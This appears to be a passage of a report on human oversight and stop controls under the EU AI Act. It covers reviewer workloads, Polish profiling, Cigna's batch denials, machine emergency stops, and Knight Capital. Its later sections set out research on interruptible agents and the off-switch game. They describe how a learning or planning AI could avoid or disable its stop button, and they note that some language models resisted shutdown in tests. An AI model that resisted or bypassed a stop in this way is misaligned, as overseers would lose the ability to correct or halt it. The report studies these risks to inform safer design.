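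With only four people, it would have 24 hours of review time, or 72 seconds a case. That is hardly enough for an official to open the dismissal letter, find the date and recalculate the award. At 6 minutes each, the four could properly review 240 cases, or one in five, and the other 960 would get no real review.

The result depends directly on the 6-minute figure, so the authority should measure it. It could time experienced officials as they assess, without hurrying, a sample of files that includes some difficult ones. Existing logs are a poor guide because they show how long people take under the present workload rather than how long they need.

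Overrides take longer than acceptances, and a staffing plan that ignores this discourages officials from overriding. If officials override one proposal in ten and each override takes 15 minutes instead of 6, the 120 overrides add 18 hours of work and the authority needs 23 people instead of 20. With only 20, every official who corrects the software falls behind, and the quickest way to catch up is to accept the next few proposals unread. If holidays and illness keep 15% of staff away on a typical day, the authority needs to employ about 27 people.

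An authority without enough staff for this could spend more time on difficult cases than on simple ones. At 3 minutes for each of 1,000 simple cases and 12 minutes for each of 200 difficult ones, the work takes 90 hours, or 15 people before allowing for overrides and absences. Sorting the cases is difficult, however. If the software does it, the family with last year's income will look simple, because on paper both parents still have steady jobs. It would be safer to sort by what families report themselves, such as a recent change of job, and to move some of the simple cases into the full review at random. If even that takes too many people, the authority has to use the software for fewer cases or not at all.

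This calculation also matters for the GDPR's rule about solely automated decisions. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper on that rule, cites EU guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes it meaningful. Whatever definition regulators adopt, an authority that has budgeted 72 seconds per case will find it hard to argue that its officials weigh the evidence.

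### Polish job centres

Job centres in Poland used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in profile II had access to the widest range of training and subsidised work, while those in profile III had no right to any regular programme. The software followed simple fixed rules and was not AI, but the clerks were in much the same position as the aid official.

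In the system described in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the software took eight facts from the person's file, and a clerk added 16 answers from fixed lists during an interview. The software turned the answers into points, weighted the totals and recommended a profile. The clerk made the final choice and had to justify it only if it differed from the recommendation.

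Clerks corrected fewer than 4% of the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's abolition, reports that the share was just under 1% in early statistics.

The people who used the software did not think it was nearly always right, though that could explain such a low figure. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff rather than job centres.) AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

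*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) similarly found that clerks hesitated to override the algorithm even when they were critical of it. Their reluctance depended on government policy and the organisation they worked in. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, adds professionalism and technology to the factors that shape oversight. A course on automation bias would therefore have solved only part of the problem, since clerks who already distrusted the software still hesitated to correct it.

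Some clerks chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so the official correction rate understates how often clerks used their own judgement. Because they did this in secret, nobody could check whether they were being fair, and the ministry could not learn from their corrections.

The clerks also had a poor basis for judging the results. The law called for help that suited each person's needs, but the labour ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The ministry kept the formula secret and argued that unemployed people would manipulate their answers if they knew it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court to obtain it.

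The state audit office then found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it because parliament, rather than a minister, had to specify which personal data it could use. The government abolished profiling in 2019. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' review was genuine, so a better-drafted law might have let a ministry keep both the software and the 4%.

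### Cigna's claim denials

In the United States, the health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on refusals prepared by a computer. The news organisation ProPublica investigated the practice with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. A system called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees described doctors who signed these refusals in batches without opening a patient's file.

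Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 6 minutes each, as in the aid example, the same claims would have taken 30,000 hours, enough to occupy 125 people for the two months. One doctor alone refused 121,000 claims. An override button is of little use to doctors who never see the patient's file, and Cigna gave its doctors a reason not to look for the file by sending them a monthly scorecard of how quickly they cleared these cases.

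One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid after an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after he took it. His case doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong. Few patients would have found out whether theirs was, since Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

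Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system sped up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. It also said the claim that its doctors could refuse payment without examining a case was "incorrect", but repeatedly declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He argued that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient and require many more doctors.

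A US House committee then asked Cigna for documents, and several state and federal regulators examined whether the practice was legal, ProPublica later reported. The committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't give an error rate for PXDX, because they concern a different kind of decision and because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Two Cigna members sued in California, according to The Hospitalist, alleging that the company had failed to give their claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require.

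## Building a stop control

A *stop control* is the button or procedure for halting a whole system. If the aid software starts making the same mistake in every case, somebody has to halt it, because an official who overrides one family's award doesn't correct the others.

### What Article 14(4)(e) asks for

Once the duties apply, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it. For example, a doctor could intervene by lowering an insulin pump's maximum dose, which leaves the pump running, or interrupt it by halting its dosing software.

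The provider can supply a "stop" button "or a similar procedure", so a red button on the screen is not compulsory. A phone number that always reaches a technician who can disconnect the system might be enough for software that sends out letters once a week, but it would not be enough for an insulin pump.

The system must halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. DIN's table of contents for the draft oversight standard lists a clause headed "Safe state transition" but none headed "stop button", so the drafters seem to regard reaching the safe state as the main task.

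AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however autonomous it is. The deployer also needs a business continuity plan for restoring the service the system supported.

Stopping a program is usually easy, but it is harder to protect the people and equipment that were relying on it when it stopped. Designers of industrial machinery have worked on this problem for decades, and the stop button in Article 14 resembles theirs.

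### Emergency stops on machines

The emergency stop on factory machines has its own international standard, ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). Several of its rules would suit AI systems too:

- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop function works at all times and takes priority over all other functions, but it does not disable protective ones, such as those that free a trapped person or put out a fire.
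- The person who presses the button does not have to consider the consequences first.
- The stop creates no new hazards and needs no further action from anyone.
- The machine stays off until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset permits a restart but does not cause one.
- The emergency stop supports other safety measures and does not replace them.

The rule about consequences puts a heavy burden on the manufacturer. A nurse who sees an insulin pump behaving oddly cannot work out what a sudden halt would do to the patient's blood sugar over the next four hours. The manufacturer must work that out in advance and make the button safe to press whatever has gone wrong.

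Stopping even a simple machine can be dangerous. Leuze, an industrial sensor maker, gives the example of a vertical part held up by compressed air. If the part has no brake, it can drop when someone shuts off the air.

Engineers therefore distinguish three ways of stopping, which the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 calls *stop categories*. Schneider Electric gives the general definitions, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* applies them to a robot arm. The last column of the table suggests the nearest equivalents for software.

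| Stop category | Robot arm | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cut power at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Kill the program and cancel its access, whatever it is doing |
| 1: stop under control, then cut power | The arm follows its path to a standstill and then loses power | Let the program finish or undo its current action, then cancel its access |
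| 2: stop under control and keep power | The arm stands still with the power on, while a safety system checks that it stays there | Pause the program but leave it connected, while another program checks that it stays idle |

Cutting the power at once can be dangerous, because a robot arm that leaves its path can hit someone. Similarly, a program that stops abruptly halfway through a bank transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other. A controlled stop avoids these problems, but it takes longer and requires a working control system.

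ISO accepts categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop but not category 2, presumably because category 2 leaves the power on and the machine could move again. Pausing software has the same weakness because a paused program still has its passwords, so a pause suits a routine check better than an emergency.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), turns many of these principles into law. It applies from 20 January 2027, more than ten months before the first duties under Article 14. Machines will need a control that brings them safely to a complete stop, and most will also need an emergency stop. If parts of a production line work together, their stop controls must also be able to halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

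The regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", its term for what the AI Act calls adaptiveness. Take a warehouse robot that learns shorter routes:

- It must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, so it may learn a faster way through the aisles but not a shortcut through the staff canteen.
- If software makes its safety decisions, the robot must be able to record data on how it reached them, and this data must remain available for a year.
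- People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.

Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. The manufacturer must also prevent changes to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes it makes while learning. So even if stops make the robot's deliveries late, it must not learn to ignore a stop signal. The European Parliament notes that an outside body must assess any learning component that the robot's safety depends on, such as a camera system that recognises people and halts the robot.

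EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation will be the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, and the European Union will presume that they meet the machinery rules on high-risk AI. A finished oversight standard could therefore also help robot makers, even though Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

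### Stopping software step by step

Suppose an online lender uses AI to decide whether shoppers may pay in instalments, a kind of credit assessment that Annex III covers. The system makes 40 decisions a second, and no person approves them individually. A faulty update makes it approve everyone, and an employee halts it 32 seconds later. In that time it makes 40 × 32 = 1,280 decisions.

A good stop control would take the lender through seven steps:

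1. **Stop new outputs.** The switch should be outside the AI system, at the point where its decisions enter the lender's other software. It will then work even if the AI program has frozen.
2. **Hold the queue.** If 120 of the 1,280 approvals are still waiting to go out, the lender can keep them back. It should not delete them, because real people are waiting for an answer.
3. **Revoke access.** The lender cancels the passwords and keys that the system uses to order payments. Otherwise a second copy of the program, or a task scheduled for noon, could continue to pay out.
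4. **Finish or undo actions under way.** Some payments will be half complete. The designer should decide beforehand at what point a payment has gone too far to undo, so that the software cancels those before that point and completes the rest.
5. **Hand over to a fallback.** Shoppers can pay by card until the system is back. For larger purchases, employees might assess applications by hand.
6. **Preserve the logs.** Investigators will need the version number, the inputs, the decisions and the times. The system should copy these to a separate place as it runs, so that nobody has to delay the stop to save them.
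7. **Control the restart.** Someone finds the cause and tests the repaired version on the applications in the queue. A named manager then lets it handle a small share of new applications before it takes them all.

A single press should trigger the first three steps within a second or so, without further instructions. The remaining steps can take longer, but the lender needs to plan them in advance, because an engineer who must invent a procedure while payments are going out is likely to forget something.

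After the stop, the lender still has to trace all 1,280 decisions. If the system normally approves 60% of applicants, about 768 of these shoppers would have got their loan anyway and 512 would not, but the lender has to check each decision to find out which. At 6 minutes each, this takes 128 hours, or more than 21 days for one person with six productive hours a day. Reversing the wrong approvals is harder, because many of the shoppers already have their goods. The lender might have to offer them a free return and accept some losses.

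### When switching off is dangerous

The lender can fall back on card payments, but an insulin pump has no easy substitute. Many of its users need a small, steady supply of insulin, the *basal dose*, even when they eat nothing. If the pump switches off, they can become seriously ill within hours.

The designer therefore has to separate the AI from the pump's basic function. On a stop command, the pump could switch from the AI's doses to a fixed basal dose that the doctor has set for that patient. But if the AI has just given too much insulin, even a basal dose would add to the excess, so the pump should pause delivery until blood sugar recovers and only then start the basal dose. If the pump's sensor may be faulty, its readings cannot reliably distinguish these situations, so the pump should sound an alarm and display a request for a finger-prick test.

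The nurse who presses the button should not have to choose between these responses. The responses should also run on simple software that is separate from the AI, since a fallback that relies on the faulty program may fail with it. Stopping the AI is less dangerous if a doctor approves every dose, as AESIA recommends, and is available to set doses without the AI.

A driverless car, by contrast, needs to do more after the stop command. At 108 km/h it travels 30 metres a second. If it brakes gently, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. It has to see and steer for that whole distance, and it is still in danger if it stops in the middle of a motorway. A controlled pull-over means turning on the hazard lights, moving to the hard shoulder, stopping and calling for help.

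But pulling over relies on cameras and steering, which may be the parts that have failed. The designer could add a second, simpler system that can at least keep the car in its lane while it slows down. In a tunnel without a hard shoulder, stopping in the lane with the lights flashing may be the best option left. The safe state depends on where the car is, so the designer has to define several and decide when the car should use each one.

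IEC's draft standard for wireless machine controls, *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines a safe state as a "condition which continues to preserve safety". The word "continues" matters because most fallbacks are safe only for a while.

| System | Dangerous way to stop | Fallback | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid software | Families receive no payments | Officials decide by hand, urgent cases first | The backlog grows every day |
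| Online lender | Payments stop halfway | Shoppers pay by card | The lender loses business |
| Insulin pump | The patient receives no insulin | A pause if blood sugar is low, then a basal dose | The next meal needs a different dose |
| Driverless car | The car loses power in moving traffic | A controlled pull-over | Passengers are stuck beside a motorway |

The provider should state in the instructions how long each fallback remains safe, and the deployer should make sure help arrives within that time.

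Wireless machines also need a way to handle a lost connection. Under the IEC draft, a machine stops automatically when it receives no valid signal, which the draft calls a *passive stop*. A deployer can apply the same idea to an AI agent by giving it access that expires every minute unless a monitoring program renews it. If the monitoring fails, the agent loses its access without anyone pressing anything. But a pump that loses its connection should switch to its fallback rather than turn off.

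### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. It bought and sold more than 397 million shares in the first 45 minutes of trading and eventually lost more than $460 million, Investment Executive reports. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

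The cause was that Knight had installed new code incorrectly. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and did not act on them, Advisor.ca reports. An alarm is easy to miss among ordinary emails, and sending it many times may not make people more likely to notice it.

Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight also had a tool that monitored its risk. The firm had not linked that tool to order entry, so nothing stopped automatically when Knight passed its own capital limits. Orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so the firm could have saved a great deal of money by halting trading on suspicion and finding the cause afterward.

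Halting the orders did not put Knight in a safe state either, because the firm still held several billion dollars of unwanted shares whose prices could fall. A stop plan for a trading system therefore has to cover what the firm will do with whatever it holds when the system stops.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's software was ordinary automation rather than high-risk AI, but a firm whose AI acted just as fast would need the same link between monitoring and stopping.

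### False alarms

The lender could install such a link. Its system normally approves 60% of applicants, so a long run of approvals suggests a fault. A rule that halts the system after 40 approvals in a row would stop the faulty update after about one second and at most 40 decisions, instead of 1,280.

A stricter rule would be faster but would cause more false alarms. If the system makes 3.456 million decisions a day and each application is independent of the others, the expected number of false stops a day is roughly:

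*3,456,000 × 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ*

Here *n* is the number of approvals in a row that triggers the stop. The lender can expect a false stop about once every year and a half with *n* = 40, but about 50 a day with *n* = 20. The lower setting would trigger the stop only half a second sooner, and employees would soon switch the rule off because of the false stops.

The rule is also very slow to catch smaller faults. If an update raised approvals from 60% to 70%, a run of 40 approvals would take about a day and a half on average to appear. By then the system would have approved roughly half a million too many loans. Someone still has to check the hourly and daily figures and be willing to stop the system if those figures seem odd.

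### Who may press it

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to stop the system. The deployer should often let others stop it too. Call-centre staff, for example, may hear about a fault from customers before it appears on any screen. The deployer can let many people stop the system but only a few restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than restarting too early.

This does not work as well if a stop is itself dangerous or if outsiders could reach the button. An attacker could harm patients just by stopping a hospital's pumps. The IEC draft requires safeguards against unauthorised use, such as a key or an access code, and safeguards against accidental use, such as a raised collar around a button that might hit the floor. But if an employee at the lender needs 20 seconds to log in before reaching the stop control, the system makes another 800 decisions, so it would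 be better to keep the control open on the screens of people who have already logged in.

People also need to know that a false alarm will not harm their career. Clerks in the Polish job centres hesitated to correct a single profile because they feared trouble with their supervisors. An employee halting a whole business has far more to fear. Managers should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and keep that promise the first time a stop turns out to be unnecessary.

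### Partial stops

ISO normally expects an emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but it allows separate stops for separate sections if halting everything could create extra hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The aid authority might likewise stop proposals for large families and leave the rest of the software running.

Stopping only part of a system can cause confusion. China's edition of the standard, SAC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), requires each button to show which section it controls, preferably by its position or a picture rather than by text. Buttons for different sections should be kept apart where practicable. Stopping one section must not increase the danger in another. If the lender stops its credit checks but keeps its payment program running, that program must not treat missing answers as approvals.

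The person at the screen often will not know which part has failed, so the control that stops the whole system should be the easiest to reach. People can restart the parts that still work once they understand the fault.

### Dependence and drills

The more an organisation relies on a system, the more disruption it causes by stopping it. The aid authority's 20 officials can review 1,200 cases a day with the software, at 6 minutes each. If a case takes them 15 minutes by hand, they can decide only 480, and 720 families join the backlog each day. After a stop of five working days, 3,600 families are waiting. The officials will have no spare time to clear the backlog when the software returns, because new cases already fill their day.

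A manager who knows these figures will hesitate to stop the software, even with good reason. The authority could make the decision easier by arranging temporary staff, or by paying eligible families a provisional amount and correcting it later. It also has to keep officials practised in assessing files by hand.

Drills show whether the plan works. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to let users test safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment and test procedures essential for testing. A deployer of other high-risk AI can ask its provider for the same. The lender might start in a test environment and then halt the live system for ten minutes at a quiet hour. It should measure the time from pressing the stop button to the last output, and check whether any connected program kept running and whether shoppers could still pay. The aid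 authority needs a longer drill, perhaps a full day without the software, because its fallback would fail gradually as a backlog builds up.

At least one drill should take place without warning at night or during a holiday, because the technician who knows the procedure by heart may be away when a real fault occurs.

### Does a stop button only reassure people?

Green argues that human reviewers make flawed software look safe. A stop button could do the same, since a provider might show it to regulators or journalists instead of fixing the system. Machine safety engineers already accept part of this objection. Leuze notes that an emergency stop ranks below technical protection and safer design because a person has to trigger it. ISO's emergency stop standard excludes machines where a stop would not reduce the risk.

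The objection is right about systems that cause harm faster than anyone can react, which the timing test can reveal. It is also right where nobody can see the harm. Hiring software that slightly favours men may run for years without giving anyone a reason to press a button. A button also protects nobody if the organisation has no fallback, because people will be afraid to use it. (An AI system that pursues a goal may even have reasons to avoid a stop, a difficulty that the designers of factory presses never had.)

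The objection is much weaker where harm builds up over time, as it did at Knight. A button that worked after five minutes could still have saved the firm most of its money. People can also respond to faults that nobody foresaw. The lender's automatic rule catches only long runs of approvals, but an employee can halt the system after three customers phone about loans they never requested.

Article 14 does not expressly exempt systems that a stop would not make safer. But it requires the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that a simple procedure is enough. A provider that makes this argument should be able to estimate how much harm the system could do between the start of a fault and a complete halt. If the lender cannot accept about 512 wrong approvals, it needs an automatic stop or a cap on lending per minute before it lets the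 system decide alone.

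## Stopping systems that learn or pursue goals

Unlike a factory press, a system that learns may behave differently after being stopped, because each stop becomes part of the experience it learns from. A system that plans towards a goal can be difficult to stop even if it never learns. A stop would keep it from reaching the goal, so a plan that avoids the stop may score better than one that allows it.

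### How stops distort learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that learns this way. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing.

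For simplicity, suppose each round ends after one job and the robot cannot predict whether it will rain. A trip outside earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. Sorting earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

The person shut the robot down to keep it dry, not to change its job, but the shutdowns lowered the average reward for going out. Orseau and Armstrong warn that a learning system could learn to disable the button if that earned more reward. Deleting the interrupted rounds from the training data is not an easy fix, because it is likely to introduce its own bias.

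### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When the signal arrives, a separate *interruption policy* takes over and makes the robot, for example, stand still or step back from a cliff. The learning algorithm then processes these actions as if the robot had chosen them, and the task stays the same.

A system is *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not prevent it from eventually learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. At each moment, the test compares the reward the system could expect from the best possible behaviour from then on with the reward it could expect from the behaviour it has learned. Both are calculated from the system's history, including past interruptions, and assume no further ones. The gap between them must shrink to zero over time, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever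 the system does during them.

A safely interruptible warehouse robot would therefore keep going outside, and the person would have to keep fetching it from the rain. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the rewards describe the job correctly, so an owner who wants the robot to avoid rain should change the rewards rather than expect it to learn this from being stopped.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a system meets the definition depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard ones, both keep a table with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

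- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × the estimate for the best action in the next situation
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × the estimate for the action the system actually takes next

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If *γ* is almost 1, carrying a box once the robot is outside is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning estimates the trip's value at about 1, because it always uses the value of the best next action, even in rounds when a person made the robot stand still. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, which was standing still half the time, so its estimate settles near 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays inside to sort.

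More training does not stop Sarsa from learning to avoid interruptions. In the proof, a system can get a reward of 1 per step on a route where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step on a route where nobody does. With *γ* at 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. The second is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to take it despite the lower reward per step.

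Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change, in a version called Safe Sarsa that calculates the target from an action the robot's own policy would have picked instead of the one the interruption forced on it. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are both safely interruptible if the number of situations is finite, the system can get from any situation to any other, and it never completely stops trying any action.

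### A button that sometimes fails

The proof requires that the button sometimes fail while the system learns. If people halted the robot every time it reached a certain doorway, it would never find out what lay beyond and might not learn the best behaviour. So the robot obeys a press only with some probability, which rises towards 1. In one version, that probability is 1 − 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. After 100 visits it would ignore one press in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred.

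This conflicts with the rule for machines that an emergency stop must work at all times. A manufacturer could let the stop fail only in simulation, where an ignored press hurts nobody. The real robot might then never learn what is behind the doorway, but that seems an acceptable loss if its stop button always works.

The result also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee how a robot will behave after its first fifty stops. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether designers could easily make *policy search*, a family of methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, safely interruptible. This is a serious gap today because developers commonly use such methods to train language models. Scheduled stops may need a different solution, because a safely interruptible robot learns to act as if no stop were coming. A robot that halts at 2 a.m. every night should put down its box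 first.

Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run that agent, but the proof shows that even a highly intelligent learner need not resist being stopped.

### The off-switch game

A system that has finished learning can still plan, and the worry is that it may plan to avoid being switched off. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to do so, even if it has no instinct for survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others have replied that a machine will not resist unless someone programs it to protect itself.

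*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute as a game between a human and a robot. The robot has a possible action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose an office agent is about to delete 4,000 old files. Deleting them is worth +10 to the owner if nobody needs them and −10 if somebody does. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that nobody needs them.

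| Option | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | E[*U*] | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | E[max(*U*, 0)] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probability. The formula for deferring contains max(*U*, 0) because a rational owner allows the deletion when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad.

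Deferring is never worse than the other options, because max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. An agent built to serve its owner therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, since it can learn from a press that the deletion would have been a mistake. A power cut caused by lightning would also stop the agent, but would give it no information about the files.

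If the agent is certain about *U*, this advantage disappears. A perfectly rational owner would only do what the agent expects, so the agent gains nothing by asking. If the agent thinks the owner might decide wrongly, it does better by disabling the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

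*0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e*

If the owner errs one time in ten (*e* = 0.1), deferring is still worth 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, and at higher error rates the agent would do better to bypass the owner.

The agent's best guess, to delete the files, also has a 0.4 probability of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, deferring is better only if the human errs less often than the agent expects to err. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan would have a reason to defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. The agent decides based on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified, so an overconfident agent could bypass an owner who is right.

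Real overseers often miss bad actions while blocking few good ones. The testers of Anthropic's coding agent stopped only 14% of dangerous commands. If the owner of the files caught 14% of bad deletions, the owner would have to block fewer than about 9% of good ones for deferring to be better than acting. The same condition determined whether the aid official's review reduced the number of wrong awards.

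Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve, the advantage of deferring over the better of its other two options is:

*σ² × s − |μ| × c*

Here *σ²* is the variance of the estimate and *μ* its average, *s* measures how strongly the human's choices respond to the value of the action, and *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty helps only if the human's choices follow what is good. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

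### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the robot's only aim is to serve the human, that asking has no drawbacks and that there is a single decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the value of *U* at the start and only the human learns it. This makes clear how much the outcome depends on what the robot believes.

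The robot's incentive to leave its switch alone also depends on the human's choice being its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more and then decide for itself. For instance, the office agent could search the owner's email for mentions of the files. A designer can put the switch where the agent cannot reach it, but the owner is then relying on that barrier rather than on the agent's incentives.

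Designers also can't simply make a robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the facts justify produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. An agent that asked about each of the 4,000 files would be easy to stop but not very useful. The researchers advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, which is sound advice but hard to follow when nobody knows how reliable a system's estimates are.

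An earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues would make a system indifferent to being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to resist being stopped, but also none to keep the switch working.

A more basic objection is that today's language models contain no explicit *U* whose average they calculate before acting. The theorem shows what a rational machine of a certain design would do, but it can't predict how a particular product will behave. In artificial tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated the objection, describing the game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a deliberately simple model of more complicated situations. The game is convincing as a warning to designers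 that a machine may stop accepting correction if its cooperation depends on rating its own judgement as poor or its overseer's as good.

### What developers tell their models

Some developers now instruct their models to accept a halt even if the model doubts the human's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Under it, a model should not undermine the ability of legitimate overseers, acting within their role, to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. If such an overseer wants to stop an action or pause the whole model, the model must not resist by lying, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. It may object openly and decline to take part in something abhorrent.

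This applies even when the model is confident it is right. Askell and Carlsmith argue that people cannot yet verify whether a model's values and abilities deserve that confidence. Accepting a halt should do little harm if the model's values are good, and can avert a disaster if they are bad.

In the file example, suppose the owner errs one time in ten and the agent is 99% sure that nobody needs the files. If its confidence is justified, deferring is worth 8.9 and acting 9.8, so the rule loses 0.9. If the true probability is only 60%, deferring is worth 5 and acting 2, so the rule gains 3. Whether the rule helps on average depends on how often the agent is overconfident and how bad the worst outcome is, so the case for it is strong when an action could cause a catastrophe.

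The document has limits that matter to a deployer. When those in charge disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. A model need not cooperate with people who have stolen it. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a model may not behave as the document describes.

One commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to giving a model complicated goals. The commenter argues that any failure to cooperate is a clear warning sign if a model is only supposed to follow instructions, but that people may mistake a dangerous refusal for a principled one if it also has its own values. This is a fair criticism of letting models decline tasks, but a weaker one when applied to shutdown. Anthropic wants models to accept a halt even if they disagree with the reasons, so covert resistance would still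 be an obvious failure.

Microsoft released a draft code for its own models for public comment on 14 September 2026, in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from using deception, collusion or other means to escape human control to the point where authorised people or systems can no longer reliably direct, change or shut them down (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). It also bars models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*), which could help an overseer notice a plan to avoid being stopped before the model carries it out.

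The words "or systems" are useful, because the command to halt may come from software, as with the online lender's automatic rule.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but neither is a stop control. Article 14 will require that the overseer be able to halt the high-risk system, so a provider that builds such a system on Claude or a Microsoft model will still need a switch that works whatever the model does.

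### Which high-risk systems this concerns

The theory suggests checking whether stops can influence what the system learns and whether the system can choose actions that affect its own stop control.

| System | Can stops affect what it learns? | Could it act against a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed aid software or credit scoring | No | No, it only produces proposals or decisions |
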